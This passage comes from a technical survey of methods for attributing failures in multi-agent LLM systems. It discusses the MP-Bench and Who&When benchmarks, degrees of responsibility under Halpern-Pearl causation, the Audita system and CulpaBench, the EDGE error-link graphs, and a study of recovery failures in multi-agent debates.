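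A later study, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5 on both benchmarks by prompting it directly. GPT-5 named the labelled Who&When step in 12.1 per cent of hand-crafted runs and 18.3 per cent of algorithm-generated ones. Its nDCG@5 on the corresponding parts of MP-Bench was 0.36 and 0.64. The same model can therefore score poorly on one benchmark and fairly well on the other, as the MP-Bench paper's argument would lead one to expect.

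Other results in that study suggest that the models cause some of the errors. The four methods it tried on both benchmarks came out in nearly the same order on each, with GPT-5 last, so whatever makes a method good at ranking errors also seems to help it find the labelled one. Adding a filter that gives the model only unusual steps and their neighbours raised GPT-5's exact accuracy over the whole of Who&When from 16.3 to 29.9 per cent. The labels hadn't changed, so at least some of the earlier mistakes came from the model's trouble with long logs.

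Single-label scores have also risen substantially since 2025 with no change to the format, and EMFA achieved its gains with the original model, GPT-4o. In the *BLADE* experiments, a model simply given the whole log found the exact step 52.0 per cent of the time, averaged over five sets of natural and injected failures. Weak models and procedures clearly explain a good part of the original result. Disputed labels may explain more of the remaining errors.

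A fairer test would ask each model for one step per MP-Bench run, then count how often at least one expert had flagged that step and how often all three had. The MP-Bench paper does not include this test, nor does it collect one decisive step from each expert. Those single choices would show how often experts match each other, and so roughly how high exact accuracy can go.

The annotation of the training data for *ReCast*, which used models instead of experts, gives a rough idea of what the second test might find. Three models from different companies each chose one root-cause step for 1,496 failed runs. Their valid answers were unanimous for 51 per cent of the runs, two of three agreed for another 23 per cent, and people reviewed the rest. Models can share the same bias, so unanimity doesn't mean that the step is right. But it matters whether a benchmark's answers are disputed in a quarter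 of its runs or in nearly all of them.

### What the experts disagreed about

An expert can miss an error. Half an hour is a short time to read 33 steps carefully when some contain whole web pages, and under the guide the expert has to flag every repeat of a mistake. An expert who missed the third of four identical scrolls would be counted as disagreeing with one who flagged all four.

Random oversight alone, at least in its simplest form, doesn't explain the figures. If every flagged step were a real error and each expert had the same chance of noticing each one, that chance would have to be 44 per cent to match the average number of flags per flagged step. All three experts would then flag about 10 per cent of these steps, two would flag 39 per cent, and only one would flag 50 per cent. In the actual data, more steps were flagged by all three (16 per cent) and far fewer by two (28 per cent).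 Some steps must have been more obviously wrong than others. The rest could be subtle errors that experts often miss, or actions that only some experts consider errors.

Judging those actions depends on the expert's standards, as with the web-first and code-first plans. The experts received no standard because In and colleagues wanted them to form their own views. A narrower question can produce much more agreement. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators used a fixed set of categories to decide whether a coding agent's failures came from the agent or from a defect in the task, and their kappa was 0.929. Answering that question is easier than finding a step in a log, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that differing standards caused the disagreement in MP-Bench.

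The experts' written reasons could help show whether they chose different steps because one of them missed an error or because they applied different standards. If one expert flags the orchestrator for a vague instruction and another flags the agent that followed it, they may be describing the same defect. If one expert's ideal action is to search the web and another's is to write better code, they disagree about the plan. Merging the reasons for each step into one text hides much of this because the merged text doesn't show which expert held which view.

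On Who&When, each expert had to pick one step, so two decisive errors could easily lead to two different labels. In MP-Bench, experts who noticed both errors and followed the guide would flag both, so joint causes should appear as several steps in the same run that every expert flagged. The 56.1 per cent of steps that only one expert flagged are evidence that experts miss things or have different standards, but they are very weak evidence of how many causes a failure had.

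The published analysis counts steps and doesn't report how many runs contain two or more steps that all three experts flagged. That number would be more useful, though some of those steps would be repeats or copies of one mistake.

### What a ranked list can and can't record

A ranked list fixes one fault of the single label because it can include more than one error. When the planner misreads the discount rule and the checker skips its comparison, an expert can list both steps and give "compare the answer with the user's request" as the checker's ideal action. A developer who counts flags over ten such runs will see the checker's errors as well as the planner's. When an agent was never called, an expert can flag the orchestrator's step and write that the ideal action was to call that agent.

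The experts' list still doesn't show how the errors combined. In the worked example, the list is step 1, then step 3, then step 4. Because the experts judge each action separately, the list would be the same whether the failure required both A's and B's errors or either one alone would have caused it. A developer reading it can't tell whether correcting step 1 will be enough. The repair sets that Li and colleagues use would show this.

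The order of the list can mislead too. In and colleagues recommend that developers fix the unanimous steps first because those are the clearest failures, but an obvious mistake isn't necessarily important. In the infant-formula run from *AgenTracer*, for example, an expert could easily miss the file with the wrong date and flag the code error that came later. With only three experts, the ranking is also coarse. A step that half of all experts would flag has a 38 per cent chance of getting exactly one flag, and a step that only a tenth would flag has a 24 per cent chance.

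Experts can still disagree about the cause when a system lists several possibilities. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) evaluates a system that ranks possible causes of faults in heavy-vehicle software. Two experts reviewed 12 cases and disagreed in 5 of them about whether any of the top three hypotheses was correct.

MP-Bench gives an ideal action for each flagged step, so researchers could test which steps mattered by substituting that action, running the remaining steps again and comparing the result with an unedited rerun. Correcting flagged steps in pairs would also help distinguish harmless steps from errors that were each enough to cause the failure. If searching the web and writing better code each made the Olympics run succeed, the experts who preferred different plans would both have found a repair that works.

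## Audita and CulpaBench: degrees of responsibility for redundant, preempted and omitted actions

The ranked lists in MP-Bench can include several errors, but they don't record how the errors combined. Audita, a system by Du and Chen, scores each agent in a failed run from 0 to 1 based on how the errors combined. The scores come from a theory of causation about twenty years older than LLM agents, and some of the odder ones only make sense in terms of that theory.

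### From causes to degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives three conditions for actual causation, the relation between a particular event and the outcome it brought about. The event and the outcome must both have happened. Changing the event must change the outcome under at least one contingency, meaning a setting of the other variables. And the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so "dropping a match and sneezing" can't be the cause of a fire.

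An extra clause allows a contingency only if the outcome still occurs under it when the event keeps its actual value, even if steps along the causal path return to their actual values. Without this clause, Billy's throw would count as a cause of the broken bottle.

This definition still gives only a yes-or-no answer. The lightning and the match are both causes in the wet forest and in the dry one, so a developer using the definition would get the same answer for a jointly caused failure and an overdetermined one.

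Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the contingency into a number. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on the event. The event's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1),

or 0 if the event is not a cause at all. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any of the six majority voters could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before the next vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

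The same calculation works for failed runs. In the ten-slip run, six slips are enough to cause failure, so correcting any one slip prevents the failure only after four others have been corrected. Each slip therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/5.

| Case | Other changes needed first | Degree of each cause |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 |
| Two errors, joint causation | 0 | 1 |
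| Two errors, overdetermination | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ten slips, six enough | 4 | 1/5 |

A degree of responsibility is easiest to understand in terms of the number of corrections a repair needs. In runs like these, where fixing one error never makes another one worse, a degree of 1/5 means that the smallest successful repair involving this error takes five corrections. Degrees are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1. However often the agents err, the degree also distinguishes between the two runs in which Shapley values split the blame equally.

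Degrees of responsibility also improve counts across runs. In the ten ticket runs where the single label went to the planner, the planner and the checker that skipped its comparison each have a degree of 1 every time, so their totals are equal.

But the measure can assign each agent less responsibility when more agents slip. If six agents slip and all six slips are necessary for the failure, each slip has a degree of 1. If four more agents also slip, every degree falls to 1/5. A developer who ranked agents from both teams by degree would place those from the team with ten slips below those from the team with six.

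An agent that made no mistake can get the highest degree of responsibility. In the four-step run with two errors, C returns the final answer at step 4. Replacing that answer with the right one would have saved the run, so C's degree is 1, even in the overdetermined version, where A and B have only 1/2 each. This is correct as a measure of causation, since everything passed through C, but it doesn't identify who was at fault.

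Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent could expect to have, given what it knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions out of both measures.

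The degree of responsibility also depends on how one models the case. Suzy's throw has a degree of 1/2 in a simple model that includes only the two throws and the bottle. If the model also includes whether each rock hit, her degree is 1, because one can hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit. Chockler and Halpern note that someone might reject a contingency in which Billy throws but misses as unreasonable, because he never misses, and then her degree is 1/2 again.

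### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen designed Audita for fleets of robots controlled by language models, where an accident would leave vendors, operators and insurers blaming each other. It can also audit teams that only exchange text. The sender of each message must cite the earlier messages it acted on and state the effect it intends. Someone must also declare what counts as a bad outcome, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person, or a wrong answer.

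Audita first discards commands that never took effect. If a supervisor stops a robot before it moves, the command to move did no harm, however reckless it was. In the preempted ticket run, the solver never opened the planner's instruction, so the solver's message would not cite it and the planner would get a responsibility degree of 0.

The next step is to grade the remaining messages using a stricter definition of cause. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) allows a contingency only to hold other variables at the values they actually had. In one of his examples, two companies dump pollutant into a river, the first 100 kilograms and the second 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. If it takes 80, only the first company is a cause,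 because its pollutant is enough alone and the second company's isn't.

Under this definition, an overdetermined run has one cause with two parts, and a jointly caused run has two separate causes. For each cause, Audita adds the number of events in it to the number of variables that had to be frozen, and the grade is 1 divided by that sum. An agent's degree of responsibility is the highest grade of any cause that contains one of its messages. This gives the same results as the original formula for the cases in the table above.

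The 80-kilogram case would probably bother a developer. The second company gets a degree of 0 for its 60 kilograms, although they added to the harm, and Halpern observes that the law would usually count that company as a contributor. An agent that makes a smaller version of another agent's mistake could also get a degree of 0.

Audita gives each omission its own variable. If an agent had a duty to send a message and did not, Audita adds the missing message to its model and assigns it a degree of responsibility, as it does for any other event. A missing halt can therefore have a degree of 1 even though the trace contains no step to label.

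Audita then tests each proposed cause by replay and reports it only if the risk of the bad outcome falls by at least a set margin. The test is exact if the operator can fix the model weights, random seeds and tools, and run replays one at a time. Running several together changes the rounding inside the model, which can change its output. For models on someone else's servers, the test is statistical. At 95 per cent confidence with 100 replays of each version, Du and Chen's formula requires the failure rate to fall by about 30 percentage points more than the margin. Reducing this excess to 10 points would take nearly 900 replays of each version.

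Audita's final report covers duty, breach, causation and harm, the four elements of negligence law, for each agent. A breach test may use only the agent's own messages and inputs, so another agent's accusation can't establish a breach. Audita also marks agents that only passed on what they received. The report would therefore show no breach by C in the two-error run, although C would keep its degree of 1.

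### One injected fault, two causes

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team that solves maths word problems from GSM8K, a public collection. The team has a planner, three solvers that work in parallel, an aggregator with a declared duty to combine their answers by a set rule, and a verifier. Du and Chen ran three batches of 480 cases with injected faults and confirmed the labels by replay.

In runs with one fault, nearly every failure had two causes, the solver's error and the aggregator's breach, though Du and Chen had expected joint causes to be rare. This was true of 56 of 57 failures in the first batch, 43 of 47 in the second and 39 of 41 in the third. Du and Chen give the range as 95–98 per cent, but 43 of 47 is 91 per cent. The figure for all three batches combined is 95 per cent.

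AgenTracer's fault injection would have labelled each of these runs with only the solver's error, but this experiment found a second decisive error in almost all of them.

However, the team's design explains much of the result. Du and Chen don't state the aggregator's rule, but if it is to take the majority answer, one wrong solver normally loses to the other two, and the team fails only if the aggregator also breaks its rule. Most failures with one wrong solver will therefore have a second cause. The aggregator's part in them counts as a breach only because somebody wrote down a duty for it.

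So the 95 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often multi-agent failures in general have joint causes. But many teams include a checker or take a vote so that one error won't make the team fail. The better such a team is at catching single errors, the fewer of its remaining failures will have a single cause.

Du and Chen looked for the same pattern in Who&When. In 108 of its 184 traces (58.7 per cent), a verifier or orchestrator not named in the label stayed silent through the decisive error. These omissions may have contributed to the failures, but the traces can't be rerun to test this, and an agent's role name doesn't establish that it was required to check that step or had the information to do so.

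Du and Chen compared methods on the maths problems by their responsibility error, the distance between the degrees of responsibility a method reports and the correct degrees. Only agents in breach count towards the correct degrees.

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| LLM judge, all-at-once | 0.589 |
| Replay of one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
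| Audita, with the correct answer | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answer | 0.159 |

The judge's error is more than three times Audita's, partly because the judge may name only one agent and so can't match a correct answer that includes two. The judge also ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model well behind the best models of 2026.

Shapley values are a fairer comparison because they can credit several agents. Their error was only 0.05 to 0.06 higher than Audita's, and with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it was lower (0.041 against 0.111).

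Without its duty check, Audita did no better than replaying one step at a time, so its whole improvement over that method came from checking who broke a rule, not from the degrees of responsibility. This is expected when nearly all the failures are joint, because each cause already passes the but-for test.

Audita did slightly better without the correct answer because of honest errors, in which a solver follows all its duties and reasons consistently but still gets the wrong result. When given the answer, Audita counts such an error as a breach. The benchmark doesn't, because it defines fault as breaking a declared duty, so Audita matches the benchmark more often without the answer.

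### CulpaBench

The maths runs contain little besides joint causation. To cover the other kinds of cause, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility where several robots work near people. They know the causes in advance because they can remove any command and rerun the simulation exactly.

Five of its scenarios test how a method handles particular causes:

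- In the overdetermination runs, two agents each order a robot to speed up, and either order is enough for the accident.
- The "inert twin" runs have the same messages, but the second order has no physical effect.
- In the preemption runs, a supervisor stops one agent's dangerous command, and a later command from another agent causes the accident.
- In the omission runs, a supervisor fails to send a required halt while another agent's permitted command keeps a machine moving.
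- In the delegation runs, one agent orders a reckless route, and others pass the order on.

| Responsibility error | Overdetermination | Inert twin | Preemption | Omission | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audita without duties | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| LLM judge, all-at-once | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Replay of one step at a time | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
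| Shapley values | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Anomaly detector | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Audita's perfect score of zero is what a correct implementation should get, because the correct answers use the same definition of responsibility and the same duties as Audita. Du and Chen wrote a separate program to calculate those answers, and it shares no code with the part of Audita under test. The agreement between the two is therefore good evidence that Audita calculates what it is meant to, but not that investigators or courts would assign responsibility in the same way.

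Replaying one step at a time fails completely on overdetermination, as the definitions predict, because removing either order leaves the other in place. The judge can name only one of the two agents. Without its duties, Audita has a higher average error than the judge (0.367 against 0.303). Degrees of responsibility are therefore also of little use here unless something separates the agents at fault from those that were merely involved.

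The judge's score of 0.500 on delegation depends partly on a convention for assigning responsibility. The correct answer apparently assigns responsibility to the agents that passed on the order as well as the one that wrote it. A developer looking for the source of the bad order might prefer the judge's answer.

CulpaBench's preemption runs don't test the hardest kind of preemption, in which removing the real cause lets a backup take over, as in the bottle example and the preempted ticket run. In the benchmark's runs, the supervisor's halt has already dealt with the first dangerous command, so removing the later one prevents the accident. The later command therefore passes the ordinary but-for test, which is why one-step replay also scores zero. Audita can in principle handle the harder kind by freezing the backup's inaction, but Du and Chen's own proof implies that none of their scenarios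 requires such a freeze.

CulpaBench also contains more overdetermination than real accidents seem to. Du and Chen modelled its scenarios on 42 public records of accidents involving robots. None of these accidents was overdetermined, and all those with several failures involved joint causation. Omissions were common. Eighteen of the 42 records matched scenarios in which somebody failed to lock out a machine, keep a guard in place or issue a halt. Teams of language models may fail differently, but the records are a reason to worry more about missed checks than about two errors that were each enough to cause the accident or failure.

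### Identical messages, different causes

The overdetermination and inert-twin runs contain exactly the same messages. In the overdetermination run, both orders to speed up take effect, so each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the inert-twin run, a safety lock cuts off the machine that the second agent's order targets. The first agent therefore has a degree of 1 and the second has 0, although the second agent still broke its duty by sending the order.

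A method that reads only the messages can't tell the runs apart, so it must give the same answer for both and get at least one wrong. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the messages lack the necessary information.

The judge's error was 0.500 on overdetermination and 0.017 on the inert twin, but the lower error probably doesn't mean that it understood the second case. The messages were identical in both cases, so the judge presumably named the first agent each time. That answer was right for the inert twin only because the second agent's order had no effect. If the lock had been on the other machine, the same answer would have been wrong.

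Audita can tell the runs apart because it also reads the recorded state of the machines. Any other method could use that data too, so the result mainly supports recording more. Text-only teams have the same problem. If the log of the preempted ticket run doesn't record whether the solver opened the planner's instruction, nobody can tell from the messages whether the misreading had any effect. TraceElephant partly addresses this by recording what each agent received, though an agent can receive a message without using it.

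### Failures without a culprit, and culprits without a message

Some accidents have no culprit. Halpern's forest model allows for this, because a fire can start spontaneously even though lightning struck and somebody dropped a match, in which case neither caused it. Du and Chen simulated 300 accidents caused by an event outside the system, and Audita assigned no blame in any of them.

The LLM judges named an agent every time in all three Who&When formats, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The anomaly detector did no better, since some message is always the most unusual. These results come from a weak judge by the standards of late 2026, and Du and Chen don't report how a stronger one would do. But the format encourages the mistake, because labels like Who&When's include no training examples in which the right answer is nobody.

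Task failures can also have outside causes. In DoVer's Case 3, a content filter ended an attempt that might have worked, and other runs failed because the web agent lacked a tool. A system that must always name an agent will hide such problems from the developer who could fix them.

The opposite problem occurs when the agent at fault is absent from the trace. Du and Chen tested this with 74 further accidents after they finished developing Audita. In each, a machine starts while a worker is doing maintenance, because nobody first issued the required halt. Every command the agents sent was within the rules.

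Audita blamed only the agent that should have sent the halt. One-step replay always blamed the agent whose permitted command moved the machine. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, unless the prompt listed the silent agent as a candidate. This exception suggests that listing all the agents and their duties in the prompt, instead of only those that appear in the log, would be an easy way to improve any method that uses a language model.

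### Who writes the duties

Audita's findings about fault depend on the declared duties. Du and Chen measured this dependence by changing only the standard of conduct and keeping the causal facts the same. The degrees of responsibility stayed the same, but the findings of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

The first ticket run has the same ambiguity. The checker repeated the solver's arithmetic and approved 480 euros, but the trace does not establish what its duty was. If its duty was to check the arithmetic, it did its job. If its duty was to compare the answer with the user's request, it breached that duty and its omission helped cause the failure.

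Du and Chen conclude that a verdict should always be reported with the standard used to reach it. This is sensible, and more open than labelling by an unstated standard, as the MP-Bench experts must have done. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that judgements about actual causes are partly subjective, but does not conclude that causation itself is. In most teams of language models, though, the duties are a few sentences in a prompt, and someone would have to turn them into rules that a program can check. That person's choice of rules would not be neutral if they had also developed one of the agents.

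Audita also uses duties to select omissions, adding a missing message to its model only if some duty required it. This excludes the omissions of the 99 doctors who were not assigned to the patient, but it means that an omission nobody thought to prohibit has no degree of responsibility.

Audita has a further limit that better drafting can't remove. One duty in the maths experiment requires a solver's answer to match the answer in its own working. If the planner's only duty were a similar one, misreading the discount rule wouldn't breach that duty, as long as the planner's instruction followed from the misreading. Audita would report that the planner was involved, with a degree of 1, but not that it was at fault.

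Du and Chen prove that some gap of this kind is unavoidable. No test that uses only the record can both clear every agent that kept to its duties and convict every agent whose wrong answer caused the failure, because an agent that causes a failure through an honest mistake belongs to both groups. Clearing that agent may be right for an insurer, but a developer still needs to know about the mistake, so the degree of responsibility may be more useful for debugging than the finding about fault.

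### Using the grades on real systems

None of this evidence comes from failures in ordinary use. Du and Chen injected the faults in the maths runs and simulated the robots. They did apply a reduced version of Audita, without replay, to Who&When. It named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of runs, slightly less often than the worst of the three judging formats with the same model, and the right step in 32.1 per cent, slightly less often than the best. Audita's reasoning about duties and structure gave it no clear advantage when it had only a log.

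Du and Chen also tested repairs, and one edit based on Audita's verdict prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as one edit chosen at random. Random editing is a weak baseline, and a comparison with DoVer's edits or a model's direct suggestions would be more useful.

The exact search is also slow. It took about 1 second with 8 interacting candidates and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each added candidate. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days. Discarding commands that have no effect shortens the list, but there may be few to discard in a long run of text messages where each agent reads most of what came before.

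Du and Chen only partly cover small errors that build up. The slips in the ten-slip run can have degrees of responsibility because the run has a clear threshold. Du and Chen exclude harm that accumulates without any event at which it becomes a failure, which may include harm done by an agent that gradually drifts out of its role.

The degrees also don't show which errors must be corrected together. Suppose agents A, B, C and D each make an error, and the only pairs of corrections that would make the run succeed are A with B and C with D. Each agent has a degree of 1/2. The degrees would be the same if the working pairs were A with C and B with D, so a developer who had only the four numbers wouldn't know which two errors to fix.

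Audita finds these sets while computing its grades. In all its test scenarios, they are the same as the repair sets that Li and colleagues' method looks for, so a developer would do better to read the sets than the grades. However, the sets still consist of individual messages and omissions. If the solver approves a total because the checker confirmed it, and the checker confirmed it because the solver had approved it, the citations record that each relied on the other, but the verdict grades only the two agents and not the exchange between them.

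## Linked errors and recurring message patterns

One error often leads to another, and seeing these links helps a developer decide which error to fix first. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) infers such links from TRAIL and MAST, two benchmarks that record several errors in each trace.

TRAIL has 117 traces of agents answering GAIA questions and 31 of agents repairing real software from the SWE-Bench collection. Annotators marked 841 errors in these 148 traces, about 5.7 per trace. They labeled each error with one of 19 types, such as a formatting error or poor information retrieval, and with the span where it first appears. A span is one recorded operation, such as a call to a model.

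Hou and colleagues use 393 MAST traces in which teams of agents solve maths problems. Each trace is labelled yes or no for each of 13 error types, with an average of four marked yes. Several types are omissions, such as failing to ask for clarification or withholding information from another agent. Because MAST labels whole traces, it can record a missing action without assigning it to a step.

Neither benchmark requires the name of an agent, although a reader can usually work it out from TRAIL's span. When the planner misreads the discount rule and the checker skips its comparison, a MAST label could record the missing verification but not that the checker was responsible. The labels also don't record which errors caused the failure or whether one error led to another.

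### How EDGE finds and tests a link

EDGE builds a graph whose nodes are error types. It draws an edge from type A to type B if A usually comes first and B is more common when A is present. The two measures are

Prec(A, B) = share of the traces with both types in which A came first,

Δ(A, B) = P(B | A) − P(B | no A).

(Traces in which both types start at the same span don't count towards Prec.)

Suppose 40 of 100 traces contain a formatting error, and 20 of those 40 also contain a context-handling failure, in which the agent loses track of earlier information. Of the other 60 traces, 12 contain a context-handling failure. Then Δ = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the formatting error came first in 16 of the 20 traces with both, Prec = 0.8. An edge must have a Prec of at least 0.55, a Δ of at least 0.05 and at least three traces with both types, so this one qualifies. Its weight is the geometric mean of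 Prec and Δ, √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.49.

This screen produced 27 edges for TRAIL and 43 for MAST. A pruning step then ruled out loops and removed edges that other edges already explained, leaving 13 for TRAIL and 23 for MAST.

These edges are only correlations, so Hou and colleagues test them by repairing the earlier error. For an edge from error A to error B, they take traces in which A came before B, have GPT-4o rewrite the span containing A, and continue the run from there. One model judge checks that the rewrite removed A, and another checks whether B still occurs. An edge passes if B disappears in more than 15 per cent of the reruns where the repair worked.

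On TRAIL, where the agents ran again, 12 of the 13 edges passed, including the one from formatting errors to context-handling failures. The MAST traces are recordings that cannot be restarted, so GPT-4o wrote the continuations. Eleven of the 23 MAST edges passed, but in about 70 per cent of those trials the judge could not tell what had happened to B.

This test is too easy to pass. Like the DoVer experiments, it lacks unedited reruns as a control. If B would disappear from more than 15 per cent of unedited reruns, an edge can pass even when repairing A does nothing. The rule also accepts an edge based on one successful repair, and at least one TRAIL edge had only one such repair.

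The reruns keep all tool results unchanged. This isolates the effect of A on the agent's later reasoning, but it misses effects that pass through a tool. If an agent searches for the wrong year, the corrected query still returns the old results, and any later error caused by those results remains.

### A second search for missed errors

EDGE uses the graph to help a language-model judge find errors in a trace. For this purpose, Hou and colleagues add the stronger untested correlations to the edges that passed, for a total of 19 edges on TRAIL and 25 on MAST. The judge first reads the trace with the whole graph and lists the errors it finds. The program then looks up which other error types those errors tend to lead to. If the edges into a type the judge did not list have a combined weight above 0.10, the program prompts the judge again to look for that type.

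The table shows a judge's scores in per cent, first without the graph and then with EDGE. F1 here measures only whether the judge found the right error types, and common types count for more.

| Judge | TRAIL, GAIA tasks: F1 | TRAIL, software tasks: F1 | TRAIL, software tasks: right type and place | MAST: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.8 → 53.0 | 43.1 → 63.3 | 1.4 → 1.6 | 31.5 → 35.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.5 → 42.1 | 26.7 → 39.0 | 1.4 → 2.0 | 35.0 → 41.6 |
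| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.1 → 30.3 | 8.7 → 21.9 | 0 → 0 | 24.4 → 40.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 25.8 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 30.1 | 0 → 0 | 17.8 → 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | 18.7 → 28.3 | 16.7 → 26.5 | 1.3 → 0 | 22.9 → 30.0 |

F1 rose in most cases, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by almost 7 points on the GAIA tasks. The biggest improvement on those tasks was in finding planning errors, which tend to come late in the graph. GPT-oss-120B's recall of these errors rose from 9 to 47 per cent.

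The second search can only add errors to the list, and some of those it adds are false. On MAST, accuracy over all the yes-or-no labels fell for seven of the eight models in the main comparison. Answering "no" every time would have scored 69.5 per cent, more than any of them, because most of the correct answers are "no".

Hou and colleagues built the graph from the same traces they used for testing. When they rebuilt it from 80 per cent of the traces and tested on the rest, F1 still rose for both models they tried, by 2 to 8 points on TRAIL and 2 to 12 on MAST.

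Locating errors in the software traces remained very hard. Half of these traces are longer than about 213,000 characters, and no model in the table gave the right type and place for more than 2 per cent of errors. Part of the problem is reading the whole trace at once. When GPT-oss-120B read the trace step by step, with the graph in its prompt, it got the type and place right for 9.2 per cent of errors, compared with 0.9 per cent without the graph. It also found 52 per cent of the error locations, but a model can find many locations without identifying any error types correctly. QwenLong-L1-32B, reading step by step without the graph, scored 32 per cent for location and zero for error types, perhaps because it flagged many steps.

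Much of EDGE's gain may come from the second search itself. As a control, Hou and colleagues replaced the graph with 12 random edges. Their scores for the five open-weight models average out as follows:

| Edges given to the judge | GAIA tasks: F1 | Software tasks: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, one search only | 20.4 | 10.9 |
| 12 random edges | 24.5 | 18.6 |
| 12 edges that passed the repair test | 25.1 | 15.8 |
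| 19 edges, including untested correlations | 30.5 | 20.0 |

On the software tasks, random edges produced most of the improvement, and the edges that passed the repair test did worse than random ones. On the GAIA tasks, the full graph was clearly better, but it also had seven more edges, which gave the judge more error types to look for. A fairer control would use 19 random edges, and each result comes from a single run. The results are good evidence that looking again helps, but weaker evidence that the judge needs information about which errors cause which.

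### What a link between error types leaves out

An edge in EDGE joins two types of error, whereas an interaction edge joins two agents in a particular run. A developer can learn from an edge in EDGE that formatting errors tend to precede context-handling failures, but not which agent passed the problem to another. Even when a trace contains both types, the second error may have had another source.

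The graph also has no node for the failure of the task. An edge that passed the repair test is evidence that repairing A can prevent B, but not that preventing B would save the run. In the four-step run with two errors, A and B err independently, so EDGE would correctly find no link between their errors. It would give the same result whether the errors cause the failure jointly or each would have caused it alone.

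Links between steps can also help to rank several suspects in one run. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang and colleagues arrange the steps in a tree according to which step called which. They train a model to reconstruct the steps of successful runs and use its errors to measure how unusual each step of a failed run is. If Z is a step's score and Z₀ is the score of the step that called it, the ranking score is

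R = Z + α × max(0, Z − Z₀),

where α sets how much a sudden increase matters. A step that is much stranger than its caller therefore ranks higher than an equally strange step whose caller was already strange. This favours the start of a problem over its later copies.

Their filter keeps the top 20 per cent of steps by this score, plus their neighbours in the tree. On MP-Bench, where more than one step can be a correct answer, the filter improved the rankings produced by all four methods tested. CORRECT, a method that reuses patterns from earlier errors, scored highest with the filter. Its nDCG@5 rose from 0.42 to 0.47 on the hand-crafted runs and from 0.73 to 0.79 on the automatic ones.

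Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how unusual a step is, not whether it caused the failure. An error that looks like normal behaviour may never reach the judge. The training runs all reached the right answer, but they may still contain mistakes, which the model would learn to treat as normal.

### Debates that fail over several rounds

Successful runs often contain mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91 per cent of them. Success may therefore depend on whether teams correct their mistakes.

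The study ran 7,300 tasks from eight datasets, on subjects including medicine, finance and coding. In most debates, three, five or seven agents first answered alone. In each later round, they saw one another's answers, explanations and confidence scores, and could change their own answers. The debate ended when the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose an answer.

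Of the 3,543 tasks that ended in a wrong answer, the study analysed the 3,211 that lasted more than one round. Language models summarised each debate and sorted its errors into six broad categories, with some debates having errors in several. On a sample of 200 debates, these labels matched human annotators' labels well, with an F1 of 0.91 for the broad categories.

| Type of failure | All 3,211 failed debates (%) | Failed, non-coding (%) | Successful, non-coding (%) |
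|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | 94.9 | 94 | 37 |
| Consensus or decision | 83.4 | 93 | 51 |
| Coordination | 53.0 | 53 | 14 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 44.5 | 38 | 39 |
| Reasoning or understanding | 43.3 | 35 | 35 |
| Communication | 14.2 | 18 | 35 |

The 94.9 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because agents that debate for several rounds and still reach a wrong answer have, almost by definition, failed to correct an error. The study also left out the 332 failures that ended after one round, in which the agents had no chance to correct each other.

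Errors of reasoning were equally common in failed and successful debates, but failures to recover were two and a half times as common in the failed ones. One recovery failure, sticking to a wrong interpretation after a correction, occurred in 60 per cent of failed debates and 8 per cent of successful ones. Premature consensus, in which agents settle on an answer without checking it, occurred in 71 per cent of failed debates and 20 per cent of successful ones.

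However, the model that labelled the failed debates was told they had failed and had to explain why, while the model that labelled the successful ones wasn't told the outcome. Being told that the answer was wrong may have made the first model more likely to label an agreement premature.

A smaller experiment in the same study avoids this problem. It used 152 pairs of debates in which one team answered a question correctly and another got the same question wrong. The labelling model wasn't told which team was right. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split nearly evenly between right and wrong answers. The experiment favoured longer debates and used a slightly stricter definition, but its result seriously challenges the idea that premature consensus separates failures from successes. Failed recovery after a disagreement, redefined to avoid mentioning the right answer,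 was also about equally common in debates that ended in right and wrong answers.

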